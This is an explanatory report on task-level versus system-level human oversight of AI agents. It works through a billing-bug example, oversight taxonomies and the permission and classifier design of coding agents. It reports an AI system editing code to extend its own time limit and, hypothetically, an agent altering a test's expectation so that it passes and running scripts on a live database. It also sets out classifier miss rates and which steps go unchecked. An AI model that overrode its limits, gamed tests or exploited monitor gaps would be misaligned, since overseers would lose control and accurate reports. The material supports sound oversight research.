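# Human oversight of AI agents at the system level and at the task level

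## What is the difference between overseeing an agent's steps and overseeing the system?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps. It may run code, edit files, send messages or make payments. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent keeps working until it finishes the job or gets stuck, sometimes after hundreds of steps. Human oversight of agents is the work people do to direct that activity, notice when it goes wrong and correct it.

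People can oversee an agent at two levels. In task-level oversight, a person decides on particular steps as the agent works, for example by approving each command before it runs. In system-level oversight, a person sets goals, permissions and rules in advance and judges results or patterns, but does not decide on individual steps. The choice between them depends largely on where limited human attention is most useful and how much damage a bad step could do before anyone reviews it.

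### From a goal to a result

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh describe an agent as having two parts. A large language model interprets the user's goal and breaks it down into a plan. An "action layer" then carries out the plan through tools, memory and outside services, and is the part that changes files, accounts and databases. Each action is a step, usually a single tool call, and the sequence of steps on one job is a run. At the end, the user gets a result and a trace of what the agent did.

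The order isn't fixed, because an agent that hits an error halfway through may revise its plan and try something else. Things also go wrong at each conversion. The model can misread the goal or base the plan on a false assumption, and even a good plan can fail when a tool malfunctions. Passi and Singh call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. They expect better agents to narrow this gap but not close it.

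They also distinguish between handing over action, which is doing the task, and handing over discretion, which is judging how to do it. A satnav suggests a route but leaves the driving to the user, whereas an agent given a goal and a set of passwords decides how to pursue the goal and then acts on that decision. Someone therefore has to check whether the agent made the right tool calls, as well as whether each call ran without an error message.

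A person can act at four points along the way:

- Before the start, she can word the goal and set permission rules, which are standing instructions that allow, block or send to a person a whole class of steps.
- At the plan, she can accept or reject the agent's proposed course of action (plan approval).
- During execution, she can watch and interrupt, or she can set checkpoints, where the agent must stop until someone approves.
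- At the result, she can judge the finished work (outcome review).

Task-level oversight happens while the agent is working, whereas system-level oversight happens mostly before it starts and after it produces a result. Plan approval is harder to classify because the person reviews one particular job but none of its steps.

### One billing error, overseen in two ways

Suppose a company that sells subscriptions has a bug that sometimes charges customers twice when they switch plans mid-month. A developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent finds the invoicing code, reads the files around it, writes a test that reproduces the double charge, edits the code and runs the tests. The edit breaks something else, so the agent edits and tests again. After about 60 steps, it proposes one code change, which a person accepts or rejects.

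Under pure task-level oversight, the developer approves each of the 60 steps before the agent takes it. If each approval takes her 30 seconds, she spends only half an hour in total, but the approvals are spread over the whole run, so she can't do much else in between. If she goes to lunch at step 12, the agent waits until she returns. In return, she can veto any step before it happens. Suppose that at step 41 the agent is about to test its fix by running a script against the live customer database. She can refuse, and no customer's record changes.

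But she has less control than the number of approvals suggests. Suppose the agent wrongly attributes the double charge to a rounding error. Each later request to read a file, edit a line or run a test is sensible given that diagnosis, so no single request shows that the whole run is heading the wrong way. Similarly, at step 44 the agent might change what an existing test expects so that the test passes. This looks like a small one-line edit when she sees it alone, but much more suspicious when she sees it with the rest of the finished code change.

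Under pure system-level oversight, she writes down the goal and the permissions, does something else while the agent works, and then reads the proposed change. This might take her ten minutes at the start and fifteen at the end. She saves only a little time on this job, but she can reuse the permission rules for the next one, the agent never waits for her, and she could run several agents at once.

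She gives up the chance to stop step 41. If she has blocked access to the live database, the script fails without her intervention, which is system-level oversight at its best. If nobody thought of that rule, the script runs. The proposed code change won't show this because it lists only edits to the code, so she would have to read the trace to find out.

It also matters whether the agent can change the rule. A limit in a file the agent can edit is closer to a request than to a permission rule. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 test by the company Sakana AI of its "AI Scientist", a system for automating research. The testers had set a time limit on experiments, and when experiments overran, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

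For some work, the process matters as much as the result. Passi and Singh make this point about science, where a finding counts because other researchers can trace how someone reached it. An agent may get the right number through a shortcut or substitution that the final output doesn't show. The process matters less for the billing fix, where a correct change is acceptable however the agent found it, as long as its steps had no side effects.

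The same dilemma arises outside coding. The philosophical paper *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical research-group leader whose agent handles her correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she reviews each reply, she is making every decision herself again and gains little by delegating. If she only reviews the patterns occasionally, the agent keeps its autonomy, but her review is too coarse to protect what she cares about, such as the confidentiality of unpublished work. For example, a weekly summary might show that the agent answered 40 journalists but not that one of those answers gave away a result.

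### Why longer jobs make the choice harder

The best-known measure of the length of job an AI system can handle comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, with the figure doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so they can be compared only roughly.

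Suppose the billing fix would take a skilled developer an hour and, crudely, that the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the job. A 27-hour job then takes about 1,600 steps. At 30 seconds each, a person overseeing it at the task level would spend thirteen and a half hours approving them. Approving still takes half as long as doing the job by hand, but it has grown from a half-hour nuisance to most of two working days, and people's attention is known to fade during this kind of task.

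Longer jobs also make system-level oversight harder. Reviewers have more finished work to judge at the end, and the agent has done more before anyone looks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half of its attempts, so someone has to work out which attempts failed.

The reliability of these numbers is disputed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. METR's stronger human testers may also have taken the harder tasks, an untested bias that could affect the doubling time too.

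The commentator Naam (2026) raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which is that work inside companies is messier than any benchmark. He compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style time horizons extrapolated from models' scores on a general capability index. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict.

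Naam's ratios concern extrapolations at 80% success, so they don't directly apply to METR's 27 hours. If he is broadly right, the pressure on step-by-step approval is building more slowly than the METR trend suggests. It would still exist, because even the billing fix, assumed above to take only an hour, already forces the developer to choose.

### An older idea: supervisory control

Engineers faced a version of this problem in the 1960s, when William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan studied remote manipulators, machines that a distant operator controls. Such a machine sometimes had to react faster than the operator could to avoid dropping what it was holding, so it needed some authority to act on its own. Roboticists still describe control as a spectrum. In *Telerobotics*, Niemeyer (2016) sets out a range from direct control, where the user controls the robot's motion with no automated help,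 to supervisory control, where the user's commands and feedback stay at a very high level and the robot needs substantial intelligence.

Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five functions, which Baum and colleagues map onto an agent's run. The supervisor plans what the agent should do, teaches it the plan by configuring and prompting it, monitors it while it works, intervenes when necessary, and afterwards learns from what happened. In the billing example, planning means deciding what would count as a fix, and teaching means writing the instructions and permissions. Learning might mean adding a rule, after an unpleasant surprise in the review, that the agent must never change an existing test without saying so.

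Task-level oversight relies mainly on monitoring and intervening. Baum and colleagues argue that monitoring can achieve less as automation grows. Close monitoring removes the autonomy that made the agent worth using, and people are bad at sustained watching. Effort is therefore better spent on planning and teaching before the run and on learning after it. The supervisor still intervenes during the run, but she decides in advance when she will do so by setting escalation triggers, which are conditions under which the agent must hand a matter to a person.

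This looks a lot like ordinary management, a comparison Baum and colleagues also draw. In Peter Drucker's account of delegation, a manager sets goals and constraints, doesn't interfere with the work, and assesses it at the end. But a manager can rely on background knowledge and conversation in ways that an agent's supervisor can't. An experienced colleague in the billing team would know, even if nobody had written it down, that the finance department relies on invoice numbers never changing. If she seemed to have missed this, her manager could ask her about it and correct her. An agent's supervisor has to put such knowledge in the instructions, and talking to the agent may not fix the tendency behind a mistake.

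Sheridan's framework also has a gap. He developed it for physical systems in which it is fairly clear whether things are going well, but whether a billing error has been properly fixed is often a matter of judgment.

Good individual steps may also fail to add up to a good run because they can neglect a person's broader aims. Baum and colleagues borrow a distinction between proximal reasons, which bear on the action at hand, and distal reasons, which are the broader plans and values behind it. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to every reason to brake, merge or give way and still fail to reflect the driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Step-by-step approval is well suited to proximal reasons, but distal reasons have to be supplied separately. Baum and colleagues propose that a person write them down as rules and values before the agent starts.

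### "In the loop", "on the loop" and other names

Writing on this subject often distinguishes a person *in the loop*, whose decision is needed before the process can continue, from a person *on the loop*, who watches the process run by itself and can step in. The developer who approves all 60 steps is in the loop. She would be on the loop if she let the steps run while she followed them on a screen, ready to stop them.

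Neither phrase matches one of the two levels exactly. When the developer on the loop halts step 41, she is exercising task-level oversight because she is deciding on a particular step, even though she let the first 40 pass. If she writes the rules in the morning and reads the result in the evening, nobody is watching the agent while it works, so she isn't on the loop in the usual sense.

Several researchers have given this last arrangement different names. Baum and colleagues list "human-over-the-loop", "anticipatory" human-on-the-loop and "containment architectures" as labels for what they take to be the same thing. Their own term, anticipatory oversight, is close to system-level oversight as the term is used here, but narrower. It excludes the review of aggregate patterns, which they class as reactive, along with intervention on single actions.

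"Task level" and "system level" are not standardised terms either. In telerobotics, Niemeyer contrasts task-level operations with object-level manipulation, so "task level" is the higher of the two and refers to the job rather than the handling of each object. In this report, "task level" is the lower level, and task-level oversight means making decisions about particular steps within a job. A person who only sets the job and judges its result is working at the system level.

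## How is the line between the two levels defined?

The line between the two levels has no agreed definition. Lawyers, engineers and computer scientists have each divided human involvement into kinds, and they often use one phrase for several different distinctions. The systems engineers Singh and Szajnfarber (2023) point out that people say "human in the loop" about self-driving cars, missile defence and email filters, even though humans do very different things in each.

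The billing fix is a good test case for a definition. A useful definition should give a sensible way to classify what the developer does when she approves the agent's 60 steps one at a time, approves its plan, writes permission rules, or reads the finished code change. Most definitions work well for step-by-step approval, but approval of a plan or a finished change is harder to classify.

### The 2019 modes and the levels of automation

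The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI named three modes in its 2019 ethics guidelines: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. *Let Me Take Over*, a paper on variable autonomy, describes them as governance mechanisms that can help achieve human oversight. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that a human in command determines how the system functions at a high level.

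In the billing example, the developer's manager is the person in command, because the manager decided that a coding agent may work on the invoicing code at all. The developer's role is hard to classify if she lets all 60 steps run and then accepts or rejects the change. She seems to be "in the loop" because nothing reaches the invoicing system without her decision, but she took no part in the work.

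Engineers had a finer-grained tool long before 2019. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank created a ten-level scale of automation for undersea teleoperation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined it in 2000 to rate the automation of each stage of a task separately. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies to sort their own agents by risk, places current autonomy scales in this tradition.

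The machine's authority rises with each level. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that these adjacent levels differ in kind, because the human's causal role changes between them.

Suppose the agent reaches step 41, the script that would run against the live customer database, while the developer is at lunch. At level 5, the agent waits and no record changes. At level 6, with a veto window of 30 seconds, the script runs. A window of an hour would give her a better chance of getting back in time, but however long the window is, the script runs if she doesn't respond.

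According to Singh and Szajnfarber, the American Patriot missile system in semi-automatic mode won't fire unless an operator authorises the engagement, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless the operator overrides it. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025), a taxonomy of ways to divide work between people and AI, also calls approval "in the loop" and veto "on the loop".

### Gates and switches

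Baum and Laux's taxonomy distinguishes a person in the loop of a decision process, whom they compare to a gate, from a person on the loop, whom they compare to a switch. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce an effective decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default without her, but she could step in to prevent, change or override one, or to change the process itself.

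The word "effective" settles some awkward cases. Suppose the company requires the developer's sign-off before any code change goes live. The agent's finished fix has no effect until she signs, so she is a gate even if signing is routine. Now suppose that changes go live at six o'clock unless someone objects. Even if she reads every line before deciding not to object, she is a switch, because the fix would have gone live without her. Baum and Laux don't dismiss her review, since she would have stopped a bad change.

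A gate is necessary for every result of the process, while a switch is necessary only for the results the developer changes by using it. If she is watching and halts step 41, the customers' records stay intact because of her, but the first 40 steps would have happened whether or not she was there.

Baum and Laux hold that approving steps is not in itself oversight. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene where necessary, and whose position lets her reduce the risks substantially. This role is corrective, so a developer who clicks "approve" 60 times without reading does not fill it, even though she is in the loop. One person can both approve each step and check whether the run as a whole makes sense, but Baum and Laux expect the two roles to interfere, because taking part in the work makes her familiar with it and takes away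 some of her critical distance. They suggest adding an independent reviewer at another level of the organisation, or tools that show her where her judgment differs from an outside benchmark.

Her place in the causal chain also doesn't determine how independent her judgment is, so Baum and Laux add a second dimension. In a *complementary* arrangement, the human could in principle reach the same judgment by other means, for instance by checking the agent's diagnosis against the invoicing code herself. In a *hybrid* arrangement, her judgment depends on how the system represents the problem. Their clearest example is a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay. They accept that the distinction is one of degree. A developer who has learned everything she knows about the invoicing code from the agent's explanations is close to the hybrid case. She may be a good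 gate and still be unlikely to notice that the double charge had nothing to do with rounding.

### Before, during and after the decision

Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of being on the loop, according to when the person can act:

- **Synchronous:** she can intervene before a decision takes effect. The developer watches the run and halts step 41.
- **Asynchronous:** she reviews what happened afterwards and changes how the system will behave in future. The developer reads the trace the next morning, finds that the script ran on the live database and blocks access for the next run. The records have already changed.
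- **Anticipatory:** she sets limits before the system acts. The developer blocks access to the live database before the agent starts.

The first distinction doesn't depend on how much time passes. If the fix sits in a queue all weekend and the developer can still withdraw it on Monday, her review is synchronous.

Of the three, only synchronous intervention acts on the individual decision. Asynchronous and anticipatory intervention act on the process that produces decisions. For example, a block on the live database stops step 41 because it belongs to a blocked class of steps, even though no one has reviewed the step itself. The block works when the developer is away, but it will also stop a harmless query that she would have allowed if the agent had asked.

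Baum and Laux regard the anticipatory mode as a different kind of control from the other two. Someone who reviews a decision, during the run or after it, asks whether it was acceptable, while someone who writes a rule asks whether the whole range of decisions open to the agent is narrow enough. Baum and Laux think anticipatory control may remain workable when agents act too fast, too opaquely or on too large a scale for anyone to react.

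Every design choice limits what a system will do later, so they also need a way to tell anticipatory oversight from ordinary design. They require that the person act while the provider's system is already in service, have a particular deployment in mind, and be able to revise her limits after seeing how the system behaves. The developer's block qualifies because the agent is already in use, the block concerns her company's own database, and she can loosen it next week. If the agent's provider had built in a permanent ban on all database commands, that would be ordinary design.

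### What counts as the process?

"Gate" and "switch" apply only relative to a process, so somebody has to decide where one process ends and another begins, which is the hardest point in this account. Baum and Laux illustrate this with a self-driving car whose driver has a different role in each of three processes. If the car needs her confirmation to change lanes, she is in the loop for lane changes. If it picks its own route and she can override it, she is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking is too fast for her to correct, but if she can adjust its sensitivity, she has anticipatory influence over it.

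The same thing happens with the billing fix. If the process is "release a change to the invoicing code", the developer who signs off on the finished change is a gate for that process, but not for any of the 60 steps that produced the change. Her company can truthfully say it has a human in the loop, even though step 41 can alter customers' records without any human deciding that it should.

*Principles into Practice*, a publication on military AI, warns that a "loop" can be anything from a high-level strategic decision to a real-time operational task, so claims about human involvement may mislead unless they specify which loop. Singh's thesis, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, makes choosing a level of analysis the first step in designing a human-AI system, before allocating tasks.

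A common arrangement for agents fits neither Baum and Laux's definition of a gate nor their definition of a switch, if both are read strictly. Suppose a permission rule sends any command that touches the live database to the developer and lets everything else through. She isn't a gate for the run, because some runs never touch the database and finish without her. She isn't simply a switch either, because other runs stop and wait for her instead of producing a result by default. If the commands that touch the live database count as a separate process, though, she is clearly a gate for that process.

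Baum and Laux give no general rule for dividing up processes. One reasonable way is to end a process at the moment a decision takes effect, which they already use to separate synchronous from asynchronous review. Edits to a private copy of the code don't affect customers until release, so there is little harm in treating them all as one process with a gate at the end. A script that writes to the live database takes effect at once and needs its own gate, switch or rule. Dividing the job this way requires knowledge of the job, since the same command can be harmless on a copy of the database and damaging on the original.

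A similar question arises in the oversight of simpler AI systems. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt et al., 2025) reports on a research seminar where a working group discussed platforms that match applicants to jobs. The group identified two levels of oversight: monitoring the algorithm's overall performance and reviewing individual matches. Reviewing a match resembles task-level oversight, but if an agent took 60 steps to produce the match, a person who sees only the match is doing outcome review, and nobody has decided on the steps.

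### Counting the questions that matter

Chiodo and colleagues instead ask how far the human's answers can change the output. They use a concept from computability theory (the mathematical study of what programs can and can't compute) called an oracle machine. This is a program that at certain points consults an outside source, the "oracle", and continues with whatever answer it gets. In their model the human is the oracle. They assume that the program has to use her answers, but not that her answers are right or even consistent.

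Write T for the program and f for the human's answers, so that the two together compute a function Tᶠ from inputs to outputs. A consultation is a *real query* if different answers leave different sets of outputs possible. The human may also order the program to stop with no output, but that option doesn't make a query real. The number and position of real queries give three types of arrangement:

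- In **trivial monitoring** there are no real queries. The program computes the same function whoever the human is, and she can only stop it.
- In **endpoint action** there is exactly one real query, at the end, and her answer is the output. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
- In **involved interaction** there is more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

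Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a route planner. If it offers the driver one route to accept or reject, she is only monitoring. If it offers several and she picks one, that is endpoint action. If it asks her about times, stops and preferences as it plans, the interaction is involved. The types are less separate in theory than in practice, because answering 20 yes-or-no questions is equivalent to choosing once from a list of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) routes. They note that a person can answer the 20 questions but can't sensibly read the list.

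By this test, the developer who accepts or rejects the finished code change is doing trivial monitoring, the lowest of the three types. Baum and Laux call the same developer a gate, meaning that nothing happens without her. Both descriptions are correct, because she has complete control over whether the fix goes live but none over what it contains. If the agent had offered her three fixes to choose from, her role would have counted as endpoint action, a higher type.

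Chiodo and colleagues also put the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 self-driving crash under trivial monitoring, since she could brake or take the wheel but couldn't otherwise influence the car's decisions. She was looking down for the last six seconds, and the first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact. The car kept going while she looked away, whereas a code change waits for its reviewer. Chiodo and colleagues miss this difference because their model doesn't distinguish between a gate, where the program asks for human input, and a switch, where the human intervenes unprompted.

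However, their model shows why it matters what happens after a refusal. If any refusal ends the run, the developer who approves all 60 steps is still only monitoring, because none of her answers can change the fix. If the agent responds to refusals by trying something else and ends up with a different fix, the interaction is involved. Outcome review is also involved when she can send the change back with comments.

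The model also handles side effects poorly. Suppose she refuses the script at step 41 and the agent tests on a copy of the database instead, which leaves the possible fixes unchanged. Her refusal then doesn't count as a real query, even though it protected every customer's record. Counting it would require including the state of the database in the output, which is another form of the problem of what counts as the process.

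Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible. Each real query gives the human some insight into what the program is doing, so one large black box becomes several smaller ones. They concede that long interactions bring fatigue and accumulated bias, and that many small answers may give the human very little influence.

### Scales built for agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, also use a scale but organise it around the user's role. They define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to operate without the user's involvement, and treat this as a choice separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

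1. As an **operator**, the user does the long-term planning and the agent helps on request.
2. As a **collaborator**, she plans and works alongside the agent. She can edit its plan directly and take over its work.
3. As a **consultant**, she gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads. She can ask for changes to the plan, which the agent then rewrites.
4. As an **approver**, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something such as a password, or wants to take a consequential action. It shows her the plan but doesn't ask for her views on it.
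5. As an **observer**, she can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The scale combines who plans and who gives permission, which can vary separately. The developer who approves all 60 steps is not an "approver" on this scale, because an approver deals with a few exceptions and lets the rest go. She is closer to a level 1 operator, but an operator also does the planning, and here the agent made the plan.

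The term "consultant" is confusing because two scales apply it to different parties. In Feng and colleagues' scale, which describes the user's role, the user is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative. In a scale by Morris and colleagues, which describes the AI's role, "AI as a consultant" is level 2, and the AI contributes only when a human calls on it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, presents the two scales side by side.

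Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level. Testers first run it on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If not, they repeat the test with approvals only, then with consultation, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. Feng and colleagues suggest that outside bodies could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that the developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent were given a new tool or environment.

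This measures how much help the agent needs to succeed, which is different from how much oversight it needs to be safe. An agent that fixes the double charge without help counts as level 5 even if it ran a script against the live database on the way, unless the testers' definition of success rules that out.

### Over the loop

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *Preposition Salad*, try to organise the growing list of terms by placing humans and AI in, on, over, along or under the loop. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, summarise the additions. A human over the loop has power over the system's goals and constraints. A human along the loop does related work in parallel with the AI. The AI controls or influences the behaviour of a human under the loop.

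The developer is over the loop when she writes the goal and the permission rules. Her position is less clear when she reviews a month of traces for patterns. Baum and colleagues equate the over-the-loop position with their anticipatory mode, and they place this review in that mode if she uses what she finds to revise her rules for later runs. If she only corrects bad results as the patterns reveal them, they call her oversight reactive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a human over the loop as one who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, without drawing this distinction. That description is close to system-level oversight, although it doesn't cover judging a single finished result.

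*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* goes further and says that approving each action of an agent on a long task is inherently impossible. The half-hour of approvals in the billing example suggests this is too strong. When step-by-step approval stops being worthwhile depends on the stakes as well as the number of steps.

### Where plan approval and outcome review belong

The table applies the three most detailed schemes to the billing fix.

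| What the developer does | Baum and Laux | Chiodo and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each step | Gate for each step | Trivial monitoring if a refusal ends the run; involved interaction if refusals can change the fix | Closest to operator |
| Approves the plan | Gate for starting the run | Trivial monitoring if she can only say yes or no | Collaborator or consultant |
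| Watches and can stop the run | Synchronous switch | Trivial monitoring | Observer, if stopping is all she can do |
| Writes rules in advance | Anticipatory switch | None of the three types | Approver, if the rules say which actions need approval |
| Accepts or rejects the change before release | Gate for the change | Trivial monitoring | Approver |
| Reviews the change after release | Asynchronous switch | None of the three types | Observer |

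Plan approval is the harder of the two cases to classify. Under Baum and Laux's scheme, the developer must approve the plan before the run starts, and after that she has no causal role unless she also watches the run or has set rules. Chiodo and colleagues have no category that readily fits a developer who can edit the plan as well as accept or reject it. She answers one real query, but the agent does most of its work afterwards, so this isn't endpoint action, and one query isn't enough for involved interaction. They deliberately set such intermediate cases aside. Singh classes both required plan approval and passive supervision by someone who can take control as direct oversight.

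The category of an outcome review depends on whether it happens before or after release. Before release, the developer can keep a bad fix from reaching customers. After release, she can withdraw the fix and tighten the rules, but some customers may already have received a wrong invoice.

The distinction between task level and system level is independent of the distinction between gates and switches. The developer acts as a gate when she approves step 41 and as a switch when she halts it, but both are task-level oversight. She is also a gate when she signs off on the finished change, but that is system-level oversight because the steps went ahead without her. A gate requires a person's decision before something can happen, but that decision may cover a single step or the whole change.

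Some of the disagreement between these schemes is only about words. For example, whether the developer who signs off on the change is "in the loop" depends on which process one has in mind. But approval and veto differ in substance, because they lead to different results whenever the person fails to respond.

Researchers also disagree about where human effort should go. Chiodo and colleagues want more points during the run at which a person's answer can change the result, while Baum and colleagues want more of the effort to go into rules before the run and inspection after it. The two proposals can be combined, since an escalation trigger is a rule written in advance that brings a person back during the run. But time spent answering an agent's questions leaves less for writing rules or reading traces. The better use of that time depends on how good people's answers still are after many questions,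 and on how many harmful steps they can foresee before the run.

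## Where do deployers draw the line in practice?

Deployers rarely use one level of oversight for a whole job. They settle some questions before the agent starts, let software decide most of the steps, and keep a few decisions for a person. They divide these decisions through many settings, including the wording of the task, the permission rules, the limits on what a command can reach, and the conditions for bringing a person back in.

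### What a person settles in advance

Baum and colleagues call what the person writes down beforehand a *normative agenda*. It specifies the conditions under which she hands work to the agent, in a form that the agent can follow and that she can later inspect and revise. It has four kinds of content, which overlap. For the billing fix, they might look like this:

- **Purposes** state what the agent should pursue and what takes priority when aims conflict. The developer wants the double charge gone, and she prefers a small change she can understand to a rewrite of the invoicing code.
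- **Authorisation boundaries** state which actions, tools and data are in scope. The agent may edit the invoicing code and run the tests, but it may not connect to the live customer database.
- **Considerations** are the values and commitments that should guide the agent where the rules don't settle a case. For example, the finance department relies on invoice numbers never changing.
- **Escalation triggers** state when the agent must hand a matter back. It must stop and ask if the fix would alter invoices that customers have already received.

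The research-group leader can't write down everything that matters, so Baum and colleagues ask her only to record what she can articulate now and to expect revisions. They also doubt that a closed list of rules could ever be enough, because the same fact may support an action in one situation and count against it in another. For instance, her agent may decline unsolicited requests from journalists until one comes from a long-standing collaborator who is writing as a journalist.

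The leader revises the agenda in a cycle. She specifies it, the agent works under it, and she then inspects what the agent did and changes the agenda. Suppose that over a week her agent declines a number of meetings, each for a good reason (the slot was taken, or the topic was peripheral). Most of the declined requests are from students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She had never written down that students come first, and she realizes that she thinks so only when she sees the pattern. Inspection can also reveal cases the agenda left open, and it gives the students a chance to object. Baum and colleagues call the cycle a spiral because each round should leave the agenda more detailed than the last.

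An agenda works only if something makes the agent follow it. Baum and colleagues list training that makes the agent responsive to reasons, limits built into its decision process, and outside limits such as sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a program can reach). These mechanisms should preserve the reasons behind a rule, leave a record that a person can compare with the agenda, and let revisions take effect quickly. Baum and colleagues would postpone any high-risk deployment that can't meet these demands.

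*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes an engineering counterpart in which developers declare an application's "behavioral envelope" and its human checkpoints in a specification. Software outside the agent enforces them, so enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's self-restraint. A boundary, such as a ban on connecting to a database, is easier to enforce this way than a consideration such as "students come first", which has to be interpreted.

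### Step 41 in Claude Code

In the manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the developer approves most file edits, shell commands and network requests before they happen. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that most subscribers would start in auto mode instead, partly because 1,053 paid testers had caught few of the dangerous commands they were shown. By late November, Anthropic listed auto mode as the built-in default for ordinary interactive sessions on every plan. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode.

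In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews steps in the developer's place. It is an automated step check, but it doesn't review every step. Claude Code applies a fixed order, and the first match wins:

1. If a permission rule allows the step, blocks it or sends it to a person, that usually settles the matter.
2. Otherwise, reading files and editing files in the project folder go ahead, apart from some protected files and the first read outside the folder.
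3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, which mostly means shell commands and network operations.
4. If the classifier blocks the step, the agent receives a reason and carries on working.

Many of the billing agent's 60 steps are reads and edits, so the classifier never checks them. One of these is the edit at step 44, which changes what an existing test expects. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* justifies skipping the check by noting that a person can review edits inside the project later through version control. Auto mode therefore leaves step 44 to outcome review.

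Step 41 is different because it is a shell command, which would run a script against the live customer database. Suppose no permission rule covers it. The classifier receives the developer's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision, and removes the output of its tools because hostile instructions could be hidden in a file or web page. As a result, if the developer never mentioned the database, the classifier's input won't show whether the agent found the database's address in a configuration file or guessed it.

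The check has two stages. A fast filter, tuned to err towards blocking, answers yes or no. If it flags a step, the same model considers the step again, reasoning at length. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff. The filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless steps, and adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the second stage raised the share of dangerous steps that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic has since changed the model that runs the check. It also gave the check more information about the environment, after which the miss rate on synthetic attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

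It's uncertain whether the classifier would block step 41. The default list covers production deployments, database migrations and changes to shared infrastructure, and a test script that writes a few rows to a live database isn't clearly any of these. The case for blocking is much clearer if the developer has listed the database as a sensitive data location, because the default rules block access to all such listed locations.

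Her wording also affects what the classifier allows. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. If she wrote "make sure this works on real data", she may have meant realistic data, but the classifier could take it as permission for step 41. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

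If the classifier blocks the script, the agent may test its fix on a copy of the database instead, which is what the developer would have wanted. She is notified but not asked to decide. If the classifier blocks three steps in a row, or 20 in the session, auto mode pauses and she has to decide. Auto mode resumes once she approves the step in question. She can't change either threshold. Anthropic specifies that in a run with no user present and no other way to request approval, the blocked step doesn't run but the agent keeps working.

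These thresholds are crude escalation triggers because they count blocks regardless of what the agent was trying to do. An agent that tries once to delete customer records and then moves on doesn't reach either threshold, while three blocked attempts to install a harmless package bring the developer back. False alarms alone should rarely trigger escalation on a long job, since at a rate of 0.4% the classifier would wrongly block about six steps in a run of 1,600.

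The classifier should never approve some categories of action. The built-in category is data exfiltration, such as sending the company's code or passwords to an outside destination. The block applies even if the developer explicitly requests the action, so she would have to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

Claude Code also has a sandbox, independent of auto mode. Permission modes determine whether a step needs approval, whereas the sandbox limits what a command can reach once it runs. Sandboxed commands have no network access by default. The agent has to name the hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews them along with the command. If the classifier doesn't approve the database's host, the script can't reach the database over the network, whatever the script contains. This is more dependable than predicting what a script will do from its text.

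### Codex puts the line at the sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more heavily on this kind of limit. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described two layers. The sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write files and whether it can use the network. Network access is off by default. The approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask.

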